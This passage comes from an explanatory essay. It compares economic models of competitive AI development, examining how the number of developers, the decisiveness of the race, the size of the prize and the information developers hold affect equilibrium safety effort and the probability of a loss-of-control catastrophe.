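Extra rivals do not make any team more careful here. A team with a capability of 1.5 is completely safe against one rival but only half as safe against four. The race still becomes safer as the number of teams rises from two to five, because the winner is more likely to be highly capable, and this outweighs the greater recklessness of every team below the threshold.

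Adding teams also reduces risk only up to a point, which in this example is four teams. With ten teams, risk is almost six times as high as with two. Each additional team raises the threshold by *e*, so for any fixed *μ* there is a number of teams at which even the strongest possible team gambles. Adding more teams beyond that number pushes the risk toward 100%.

The paper's abstract says that more teams "can" increase the danger, and its conclusion says that having fewer teams helps "in most situations". Summaries of the paper often leave out these qualifications and report that more teams always increase the danger. The next table compares the three cases, again with an enmity of 0.5.

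| What teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Ignorance is never less safe than private or public knowledge. Which of those two is safer depends on *μ* and, as Emery-Xu and colleagues later showed, on how decisive the race is.

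For three frontier developers facing a fourth, the private case is probably the closest of the three, since the leading laboratories keep their best methods and unreleased models secret. But they also publish test scores every few weeks, which gives each a fair idea of where its rivals stand. The value of *μ* is much harder to determine. Nobody has measured how much complete safety would slow a developer down, or even established what complete safety would consist of, so we cannot use the model to determine whether a fourth developer would raise or lower the risk.

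### Which assumptions the results need

The model assumes that capability has a ceiling and that all values below it are equally likely, so the best teams get closer together near the ceiling as more teams enter. If capability instead had no ceiling and followed an exponential distribution, in which higher values are steadily rarer, the average gap between the best two teams would be the same however many teams competed. Adding teams would then have no effect on the equilibrium level of safety when capabilities are public or when nobody knows them, the two cases in which entry had looked most clearly harmful. The "more teams, more danger" result therefore depends partly on the assumption that the leaders in a larger field will be closer together.

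Teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, without seeing what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions in response to the others. But teams that can respond when a rival reduces its precautions can also respond when it shows restraint, which a single choice doesn't allow. Fudenberg and Koh make this criticism in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and study two firms that advance until they decide to stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither pushes the technology past a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster occurs. Observation can therefore make a race safer, although these firms observe a decision to stop rather than a capability.

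The value of the prize is also fixed, regardless of the number of teams, and the winner shares it only to the extent that enmity is below 1. Bova and colleagues instead let the winner pledge part of the prize to good causes, which narrows the difference between winning and losing. If the winner gives away half, and teams regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls in effect to 0.5. With five teams, public capabilities and *μ* at 1, that lowers the risk from 79% to 67%, slightly more than removing two of the teams would. The pledge lowers the risk only if the teams trust the winner to pay, and a company with a decisive lead in AI might be hard to hold to its promise.

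People in the industry would perhaps first dispute the assumption that safety subtracts directly from speed. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Miles Brundage argued that safety and capability may support each other, for instance if customers reward careful companies or if useful AI has to work closely with people for long periods. The model can account for part of this objection. If better performance makes up for half of the speed lost to complete safety, the effect is the same as doubling *μ*. Risk falls, and with private information the race may move into the range where a few extra teams help. But the problem remains as long as some precautions still slow teams down.

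The reversal in the private case depends most on the assumption that only the winner is dangerous. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, each team has a 60% chance of gambling, and the model leaves out the gambles of the teams that lose. If each losing team also built its system with the precautions it had already chosen, and each system had a separate chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 28% with two teams and 83% with five.

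Teams would probably also choose differently if the losers' safety affected the overall risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled this in a race between two countries and found that both take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. Counting both countries' safety equally raises the risk from 50% to 75% when no capabilities are known, the higher score always wins, and *e* and *μ* are both 1. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that only the teams that cut corners bear the risk, while in models such as Gan's every developer adds to a shared risk.

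### The advice to merge

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. They also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, so a merger could reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. They write that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

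The model's formulas represent a merger as the removal of one team, but the effect on risk depends on which teams merge. With five teams, public capabilities, and *e* and *μ* both at 1, the risk is 83%. If the best two teams merge and keep the leader's capability, their closest rival is the team that used to be third. The average gap between the leader and its closest rival doubles, and the risk falls to 67%. If the two weakest teams merge and remain behind the others, the risk does not change. If the second and third teams pool their skills and draw closer to the leader, the risk rises, even though there is one fewer competitor.

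When capabilities are private and *μ* is 5, a merger from four teams to three raises the risk slightly, from 1.25% to 1.6%, unless it also reduces enmity. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that consolidation improves welfare only in some environments. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs includes a limited pool of resources that competing firms must divide between speed and safety.

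## Why more developers can mean faster and less safe development

In Gan's model, unlike the 2013 model, every developer can add to the risk of disaster, including those that lose the race. Competing developers then go faster than they would if they agreed on a speed together, for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality, meaning that a developer that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. The second is business stealing, which also drove the excess research in the patent races.

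### What a month of delay saves

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always spends 5% of its computing power on safety research. It also chooses a fixed share for capability research, called the research share, and serves customers with the rest. With a research share of 50%, the period lasts 18 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower developer reaches each stage with more of it.

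The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI. The hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs, given that it has not happened yet. More capable systems and faster advances raise the hazard, and safety knowledge lowers it. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise be. Adding up the hazard over the period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

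Delay lowers cumulative hazard by giving safety researchers time to learn more before each stage, but raises it by keeping systems that are already dangerous in use for longer. At a research share of 50%, a month's delay removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds 0.026 through longer exposure, for a net reduction of about 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's units. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a month's delay lowers that probability by about two percentage points.

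Gan calls this net saving the value of a month, *V*. *V* falls as development slows, reaching about 5% a month when the research share is 11%. If developers learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative, and slowing down would only prolong the danger.

### When developers accept the delay

Suppose *N* equal developers compete for a prize worth *Π*. Each also has a business worth *B*, which it keeps whether or not it wins, unless there is a catastrophe. The prize's share of everything at stake for the industry is *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*). Developers discount the future at a rate of *r* per month. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by *e*<sup>*κ*</sup>, where *κ* is the race's decisiveness.

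A common rule that slows every developer by a month saves the whole of *V* but costs *r* because all the profits arrive a month later. Nobody's chance of winning changes, since they all slow down together. The industry as a whole therefore gains from another month of delay as long as *V* is at least *r*.

A developer that slows down alone faces a different calculation:

1. It saves only *V*/*N*, because its own system carries only one *N*th of the industry's hazard.
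2. It also loses *r*, because its own profits arrive a month later.
3. Its chance of winning falls by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the developer's expected payoff, *Π*/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

It accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

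The right-hand side is the developer's hurdle, the smallest hazard saving for which it will accept another month. It exceeds the common rule's hurdle of *r* by (*N* − 1)*r* because of the hazard externality and by a further *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* because of business stealing.

In Gan's main example, *r* is 0.25% a month and the prize is worth three times *B*, so *π* is one half with three developers. The decisiveness *κ* is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

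The table shows what happens as the number of developers changes.

| Developers | *Nr* (% a month) | Business stealing (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
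| Any number, common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

With four developers, the hurdle is so high that each developer puts everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research. A fifth developer raises the hurdle again, but the research share can't rise further.

The common rule in the last row is close to a pause. Developers finish using 0.06% of their computing power only because the total grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Gan also considers milder rules that may delay the end by at most a year. The best of these has a research share of 7.7% and brings the probability of catastrophe to 47%, slightly below the figure for a two-developer race.

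### The 75% is an assumption

The row for three developers is a starting point, not a finding about risk. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and chose *κ* so that three developers would settle on a research share of 50%. The results are the changes from that starting point, such as the fall from 75% to 53% with two developers and the rise to 81% with four.

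Gan also fits the model to a lower starting risk. If three developers racing at a 50% share face a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The hurdle for three developers is then only 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The same formula gives hurdles of roughly 1.1% for two developers and 2.3% for four, so adding a developer still pushes each one to go faster.

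But a head start also matters much less in the lower case. To reproduce a 50% share when delay saves so little, *κ* has to be about 0.01, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by only 1.12. Someone who believes that the risk is 25% and that a year's lead would matter a great deal should expect developers to race harder than this version assumes.

No value of *κ* fits a starting risk below about 11.8%, because the hazard externality and impatience would then push research above 50% even if speed did not improve a developer's chance of winning. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

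### How the two forces combine

Removing either force would greatly slow the race. With both forces, three developers choose a research share of 50% and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If the prize were awarded by lottery, regardless of speed, the share would be 0.33% and the probability 12%. If each developer instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the share would be 3.1% and the probability 33%.

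The forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from taking business from rivals. The share of the risk that comes from business stealing therefore depends on the order in which the forces are removed. Business stealing accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed second. At a starting risk of 25%, the figures are 69% and 20%.

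A policy may therefore work even if it addresses only one of the two forces. Prize-sharing weakens business stealing, while liability for harm to others would make a developer count more of the danger. In this model, either could help considerably, but neither would slow developers to the pace a common rule would set.

### If each developer brings its own danger

The table assumes a given amount of industry hazard, which Gan divides among the developers. If all use the same research share, total hazard is therefore the same with five developers as with two. Under this assumption, a newcomer makes each existing developer's system less dangerous. This helps to separate the effect on incentives from the effect of having a larger number of dangerous systems, but it is an odd description of real entry, since a government starting to build a model would not make OpenAI's next one safer.

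Beyond three developers, the hurdle keeps rising only because each developer is assumed to count a smaller part of the hazard, a quarter with four developers instead of a third with three. Dividing each hurdle in the table by *N* gives what a single developer gains from a month of speed, which is 2.5% with two developers, 2.75% with three, 2.7% with four and 2.5% with five. This gain hardly changes, and it falls slightly after three.

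Gan therefore also considers a version in which every developer carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original total. The condition for accepting a month's delay becomes

*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)*π*.

With the same inputs, the hurdle is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth developer would lead each of the others to slow down a little.

Total risk still rises because there are more dangerous systems. Even if all four developers cut their research share from 50% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would be about 76%, slightly more than with three. A hurdle of 8.0% requires a smaller cut, so the probability is between 76% and 84%. Gan finds that total risk increases with every added developer from one to five, but shows this for only one set of numbers.

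The model thus supports the claim that a fourth developer adds danger more firmly than the claim that it makes the other three more reckless. This distinction affects how to respond to a new entrant. Even a careful entrant can do harm if it makes incumbents more reckless, but otherwise the harm depends mainly on how dangerous its own systems are.

### Why publishing everything would slow the race

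Suppose every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from the same knowledge. In Gan's model, they then choose the same pace that the common rule would set, even if there is no such rule.

When developers share research, a discovery moves them all forward by the same amount, so business stealing disappears and each developer wins with probability 1/*N* whatever it does. The hazard externality also disappears. With separate research, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only one *N*th of the danger. With shared research, its extra effort brings everyone's finish forward by one *N*th as much as if all of them had sped up, and raises the total hazard in the same proportion. Each developer therefore compares the full *V* with *r*, and the average research share falls from 50% to 0.06%.

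This runs against the common view that openness speeds up AI. Both can be right, because sharing makes each experiment more useful but also reduces the reward for doing it, which is the effect the model describes.

Real releases don't fully meet the result's assumptions. They usually come late, which preserves part of the head start. With *κ* at 0.075, a developer that publishes three months late has odds about 25% better than a rival's until it publishes. Developers also keep some findings private, and each one restores a reason to hurry. An open-weight release, for example, may reveal little about how to build the next model. Published findings also reach foreign rivals and people who want to misuse them. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, and it doesn't cover misuse because the only catastrophe it includes is loss of control.

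A weaker policy, such as letting outsiders monitor how much computing power goes to safety, would not have the same effect. It would not make capability findings public, so a developer could still get ahead.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead study what happens when more firms divide the same pool of resources. They find that splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed and raises the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if a firm reaches it, leads to doom.

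An invented example with the same trade-off shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm splits its budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and if it wins, the probability that its system is safe equals the fraction of its budget spent on safety. A firm gains only if it wins and its system is safe. In equilibrium, each of *N* equal firms spends a fraction (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1) of its budget on speed, which is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 43% with four. Total safety spending therefore falls from 67% of the combined budget with two firms to 57% with four.

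More developers can mean faster and less safe development because each firm's own spending makes up less of the total when it has more rivals. If one of two firms increases its spending on speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about half a percent. For one of four firms, the same increase raises the chance by three quarters of a percent, with the same loss of safety.

The two models also differ in why speed is dangerous. In Gan's model, safety researchers keep their computing power but have less time, while in the fixed-pool model they lose resources directly.

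Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

Competing for a prize with a negative expected value can be rational if staying out would be worse. Suppose that safe success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. A firm that succeeds has an expected payoff of −20. If a rival would otherwise succeed with the same risk, staying out has an expected payoff of −60, because the firm would still suffer from a catastrophe but have no chance at the prize. It therefore does better to race, although both firms would prefer that nobody did. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, saying that since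 a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, they "may as well participate".

If this is right, a company's willingness to invest billions in AGI is weak evidence that it expects a good outcome. Its executives could sincerely warn of disaster, ask for rules that bind everyone, and keep racing until those rules are in place. A company that wanted rules to keep out newcomers could behave the same way, so the model cannot establish which motive a company has.

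More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, additional resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. In a more crowded race, the same resources could increase the danger. The economists also find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments, so adding a competitor is not always harmful in this model.

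### A race that the size of the disaster cannot stop

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more extreme version of the same conclusion with only two players. Each decides whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. If a disaster would harm both equally, and is equally likely whoever deploys, the expected loss is the same either way and doesn't affect the choice. For example, suppose deployment costs 10, has a 50% chance of being safe and gives the follower nothing. A player would rather lead than follow whenever AGI is worth more than 20, no matter how bad the disaster would be. But if a disaster means a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these two values, from 20 to 120, the suicide region. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises its upper limit to 220.

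The size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. If holding back meant that nobody deployed for another year, it would matter again. In Gan's model it always matters, because a developer that slows down removes its own part of the danger. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more than two players but does not model that case. The suicide region is therefore an argument about racing in general and does not show that a third or fourth competitor makes things worse.

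### What the results depend on

In Gan's model, the decisiveness of the race, *κ*, matters at least as much as the number of developers, but nobody has measured it for AI. Halving *κ* leads three developers to choose a research share of 8% and face a 49% probability of catastrophe, a slightly greater improvement than removing one developer would bring. Doubling *κ* makes them race as hard as four developers do in the main example.

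Fixing safety research at 5% of computing power is a more serious restriction. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the developers' payoffs, so a developer that could choose its safety effort would move computing power from customers to safety. To avoid this, Gan sets the safety share and then tests higher values. If every developer has to devote 25% to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the research share rises from 50% to 75%. Developers respond to the lower danger by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it would have to reduce the danger by increasing safety effort.

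Leaving out revenue also makes the race look faster than it could be. With four developers, each puts 95% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. Few companies could pay for their chips without that revenue. A model that included revenue would probably give a lower research share, and the difference between three developers (75%) and four (81%) could be larger or smaller.

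These examples also assume that the developers are equal, but a newcomer may be behind. In Gan's contest, a fourth developer a year behind three tied leaders would win 12% of the time. Each leader would still gain about 2.7% by moving a month faster, so the leaders would have little reason to change their pace unless they also began to see less of the danger as their own.

Gan's developers, like the teams in the 2013 model, choose only once and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* instead models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety improves at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only when the more capable firm's capability exceeds what safety progress allows. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

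The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would lower the payoff from racing by the same amount as in the model. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and firms cannot sustain pacing, which means slowing down so that safety can keep up. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are possible. When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

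The middle range exists because of business stealing, since its width is (1 − *g*)*β*. Inside it, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects its rival to race no matter what. High risk can therefore restrain competitors, contrary to Tan's result, when each can see what the other is doing and respond. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether a third would undermine this mutual restraint, although each firm would then have another rival to watch.

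Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to deploy a system immediately or test it first. The advantage of being first can make both deploy too early, especially if their systems are so similar that both are likely to be safe or unsafe together. But similarity also means that one firm's release reveals whether the other's system is safe. If private testing is not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to deploy first, and deployment comes later than would maximize their joint profit. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, so this reason for waiting applies to failures that people can survive and correct, but hardly at all to a permanent loss of control. The direction of the effect is disputed even for shared disasters. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*,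 found that additional players reduce recklessness, but a year later co-wrote the fixed-pool model, in which more firms increase the risk.

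## When more competitors mean less recklessness

Having more competitors can also make each of them more careful. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, derives this result from a problem in the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physics that determined whether it would was the same for every country, so the danger to everyone depended on the largest bomb that anyone set off. The paper applies the same structure to AI.

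### The loosest choice sets the risk

Each of *N* players chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but beyond some critical level they cause a disaster that harms all players equally. The critical level is the same for everyone, and nobody knows what it is. The probability of disaster therefore depends only on the loosest choice any player makes, which economists call a weakest-link problem.

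If no disaster happens, the players compete for a prize in a Tullock-style contest. A player that chooses looseness *x* wins with probability *x*<sup>*α*</sup> divided by the sum of every player's *x*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *α* is the decisiveness of the race. When one of two players is twice as loose as the other, it wins 67% of the time if *α* is 1 and 89% of the time if *α* is 3.

Losing the contest safely is worth 0, winning is worth *π*, and a disaster is worth −1, so *π* measures how much a player wants to win compared with how much it wants to survive. A player with a *π* of 0.1 would gamble only if winning were at least ten times as likely as disaster. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, recalled thinking at first that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity, a view that corresponds to a *π* of 0.

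In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint, even if some want to win more than others. A player stricter than its loosest rival could relax its restraints to match and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger, because the rival's choice already sets the risk.

### Why the gain shrinks faster than the loss

If all players are at the same level and one loosens its restraints by 1%, its chance of winning rises by *α*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. The factor (*N* − 1)/*N*², which also determined how much each rival spent in Tullock's contest, falls as more players join because a small advantage is less likely to beat all of them. When *α* is 3, the increase is 0.75 percentage points with two players, 0.48 with five and 0.27 with ten.

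If the extra looseness causes a disaster, the player loses 1 for the disaster and *π*/*N* for the prize it could have expected. The loss of 1 is the same however many players there are because, in Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". With *π* at 0.1, the total loss is 1.05 with two players, 1.02 with five and 1.01 with ten. Going from two players to ten therefore cuts the gain by 64% and the loss by only 4%.

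To get a figure for the risk, assume that it rises in proportion to looseness. If *P* is the probability of disaster, loosening by 1% then adds 1% of *P*. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives

*P*/(1 − *P*) = *απ*(*N* − 1)/(*N*(*N* + *π*)).

The table gives the results when *π* is 0.1. The formula covers only small changes, but with many players, a player can gain by loosening a lot even when it would not gain by loosening a little. With ten players and *α* at 3, for example, a player would gain by almost doubling its looseness if the risk were only 2.6%. The table therefore also gives the lowest risk at which no change of any size would benefit a player.

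| Players | *α* = 3, formula | *α* = 3, any change | *α* = 30, formula | *α* = 30, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 35% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Risk falls with every added player in all four columns, but more slowly when players can make large changes. The number of players affects risk much less than decisiveness does. A fourth player lowers the risk by about one percentage point when *α* is 3, while raising *α* from 3 to 30 multiplies the risk by six or more.

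A single developer would have no one to beat and would stay within the limits it knew to be safe. In this model, the danger therefore begins with the second developer and is greatest with exactly two. A merger that reduced three developers to two would increase the risk, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues' advice to encourage mergers. A merger that left only one developer would end the race.

### How much the prize is worth

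The result holds for every added player only if *π* is at most 1. When *π* is large, a player's main loss in a disaster is its chance at the prize, and that chance shrinks as others join. According to the formula, adding a player to a race of *N* players lowers the risk only if *π* is below *N*² − *N* − 1. The limit is 1 for a third player, 5 for a fourth and 11 for a fifth.

Polborn considers a limit of 1 on *π* to be mild. A player with a *π* of 1 would accept a coin toss between winning and disaster, which almost everyone would refuse whatever the prize.

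That is persuasive for people who expect to die in a disaster, but less so for a company that considers only its own value. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth three times the business that a developer would lose, so *π* is 3. With *α* at 1, the risk under Polborn's formula rises from 23% with two players to 25% with three, then falls to 24% with four and 23% with five.

The alternative version of Gan's model, in which each developer carries a fixed hazard, has the same peak at three. Despite their differences, the number of competitors affects the incentive to win in exactly the same way in both models. If the prize in the alternative version were worth less than each developer's existing business, the pressure to hurry would also fall from the second developer onward.

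### What a new player is like

The common level depends only on the player with the highest *π*, because the others match whatever it chooses. When *α* is 3, three players with a *π* of 0.1 face a risk of 6.1%. A fourth player with the same *π* lowers the risk to about 5%, but one with a *π* of 0.2 raises it to 9.7%. If the newcomer values winning just a fifth more than the others do, the benefit of its arrival disappears. How much an entrant values winning can therefore easily matter more than the addition of a competitor.

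A cautious entrant cannot lead others to be more cautious in this model, because all developers choose at once and the entrant does best to match the others. In the 2026 fixed-pool model, however, a firm can benefit from credibly committing to move more cautiously, because its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. Gan finds that this response depends on the number of rivals, so a larger field can weaken a careful developer's influence. If one of *N* equal developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each developer's existing business. When the prize is worth three times that business, a single rival slows down, two rivals do not react, and three rivals speed up.

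### When extra players do not help

The table shows the risks in the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which every player abandons all restraint. If one player does so, the others gain nothing from holding back. Following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, Polborn assumes that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that it is the only equilibrium if they move in turn. But if they choose at the same time, each has to trust that nobody else will abandon restraint, which is probably harder with five competitors than with two. The model leaves out this difficulty, which could outweigh the small benefit of an extra player.

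Extra players also make no difference once the race is decisive enough. For any prize, however small, there is a value of *α* above which the only equilibrium is to drop all restraints. For example, if the technology carries a 30% risk without restraints, players would accept the full 30% when *α* is 30, whether there are two of them or five.

In the model, the only downside to loosening restraints is the added risk. If players also had to pay for a stronger technology, a high *α* would not necessarily lead to extreme recklessness, and players that valued winning much less could choose to stay behind. This is closer to frontier AI, where building a stronger model means buying more chips as well as taking fewer precautions.

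### Why the models disagree

In each of these models, a competitor weighs its gain from cutting corners against the expected loss from the added risk of disaster. Adding a rival makes the competitor more careful if the gain shrinks by more than the expected loss. That loss depends on how much the competitor would lose in a disaster and how likely its own carelessness is to cause one. In the models where more competitors are harmful, one or both of these factors usually shrink as rivals join.

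Changing one assumption in Polborn's model can reverse the effect of adding players. With *π* at 0.1 and *α* at 1, the original model gives a risk of 2.3% with two players and 1.5% with five. If each player instead loses only its chance at the prize in a disaster, the risk rises from 33% with two players to 44% with five. Each of five equal players has only a one-in-five chance at the prize, and so has little to lose. The contest is otherwise the same, and the loosest player still sets the risk.

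How much a real developer has to lose depends partly on who makes its decisions. Executives who fear for their own lives have just as much to lose after a rival enters. Investors, as investors, can lose at most the value of the company. If that value rests mainly on the hope of winning, it falls with each serious rival, but a company with a large existing business still has that business to lose.

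A fixed stake is not enough to make extra rivals helpful. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a team's own carelessness is less likely to matter as rivals join. If we put this assumption into Polborn's model and keep the loss from a disaster at 1, the risk rises from 4.3% with two players to 6.8% with five. Gan's main version divides a given amount of danger among the developers, and averaging the players' hazards in this way also raises the risk, from 4.5% to 7.3%.

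In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race between two states, shared responsibility also weakens care when the loser's precautions count. In their simulations of a decisive race where both states' precautions counted about equally, the danger could reach its maximum even when enmity was fairly low. Under weakest-link risk, by contrast, a player that becomes less careful than all the others causes the entire increase in danger. Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that people contribute much more to a shared good when the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. Competition for the prize removes much of that advantage in Polborn's model, but a player still can't rely on anyone else's care to offset its own recklessness.

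### One shared danger or several

Polborn's result about total risk also depends on the critical level being the same for everyone, so five equally loose players are no more dangerous together than one of them would be alone. If each player's system instead had an independent chance of causing a disaster, and each player's risk stayed at the formula's value for *α* = 3, two players with risks of 6.7% each would have a combined risk of about 13%, and five with risks of 4.5% each would have a combined risk of about 21%.

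This calculation does not describe an equilibrium. With separate dangers, a player could remove its own 6.7% risk by restoring its restraints, and an even chance at a prize worth 0.1 would not justify keeping that risk. When *α* is 1, players do accept such risks in equilibrium. Each player is then more careful with five players than with two, and its own risk falls from 2.3% to 1.5%, but the risk of at least one disaster rises from 4.6% to 7.5%.

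Real dangers probably lie between these extremes. Developers may share a flaw because they use similar methods, but each can also make its own mistakes in training or security. By the same arithmetic, five players would be no more dangerous than two only if about four fifths of each system's risk came from a shared flaw. For four players to be no more dangerous than three, the share would have to be about three quarters.

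Choi and colleagues note that developers now build most advanced language systems on a small set of foundation models, and that these systems may inherit the same problems. Similarity reduces the danger that each additional system adds, but in their two-firm model it also encourages premature releases. A head start is valuable only if the rival's system is safe enough to compete, and when the systems are similar, a firm whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too.

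### Whether entrants bring resources

The players in Polborn's 2025 model have no budgets. An entrant neither brings money nor takes any from the others, and the only drawback of safety is a weaker technology. In the fixed-pool model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Polborn co-wrote, speed and safety draw on the same budget. The opposite results therefore come from different descriptions of the race, not from rival groups of researchers.

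New resources do not necessarily make competitors less reckless, but they change how much safety work gets done. In the earlier invented example of a fixed pool, each firm would shift the same share of its budget to speed even if the newcomers brought new money. Going from two firms to four would lower total safety spending by 14% if all four split the original money, but raise it by 71% if each newcomer brought a budget as large as an incumbent's.

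The next table shows the effect of adding competitors under each assumption. The percentages are the overall risk with two competitors and with five. The first six rows use Polborn's contest with *α* at 1 and, except in the second row, *π* at 0.1. The seventh uses the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Each competitor's recklessness | Overall risk | Two → five |
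|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared danger, set by the loosest player, with a fixed stake | Polborn | Falls | Falls | 2.3% → 1.5% |
| The same, but the prize is worth three times the stake | Variant of the first row | Rises up to three, then falls | Rises up to three, then falls | 23% → 23% |
| The same as the first row, but a disaster costs only the chance of the prize | Variant of the first row | Rises | Rises | 33% → 44% |
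| Only the winner can cause a disaster | Armstrong and colleagues, unknown capabilities | Rises | Rises | 4.3% → 6.8% |
| Competitors divide a given amount of danger | Gan, main version | Rises | Rises | 4.5% → 7.3% |
| Each competitor adds its own danger | Gan, alternative version | Falls if the prize is small | Rises | 4.6% → 7.5% |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster, capability matters greatly and each team knows only its own | Armstrong and colleagues, private capabilities | Rises | Falls at first, then rises | 3.0% → 1.3% |
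| More firms divide a fixed pool of resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rises | Rises | – |

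## How being ahead or behind changes risk-taking

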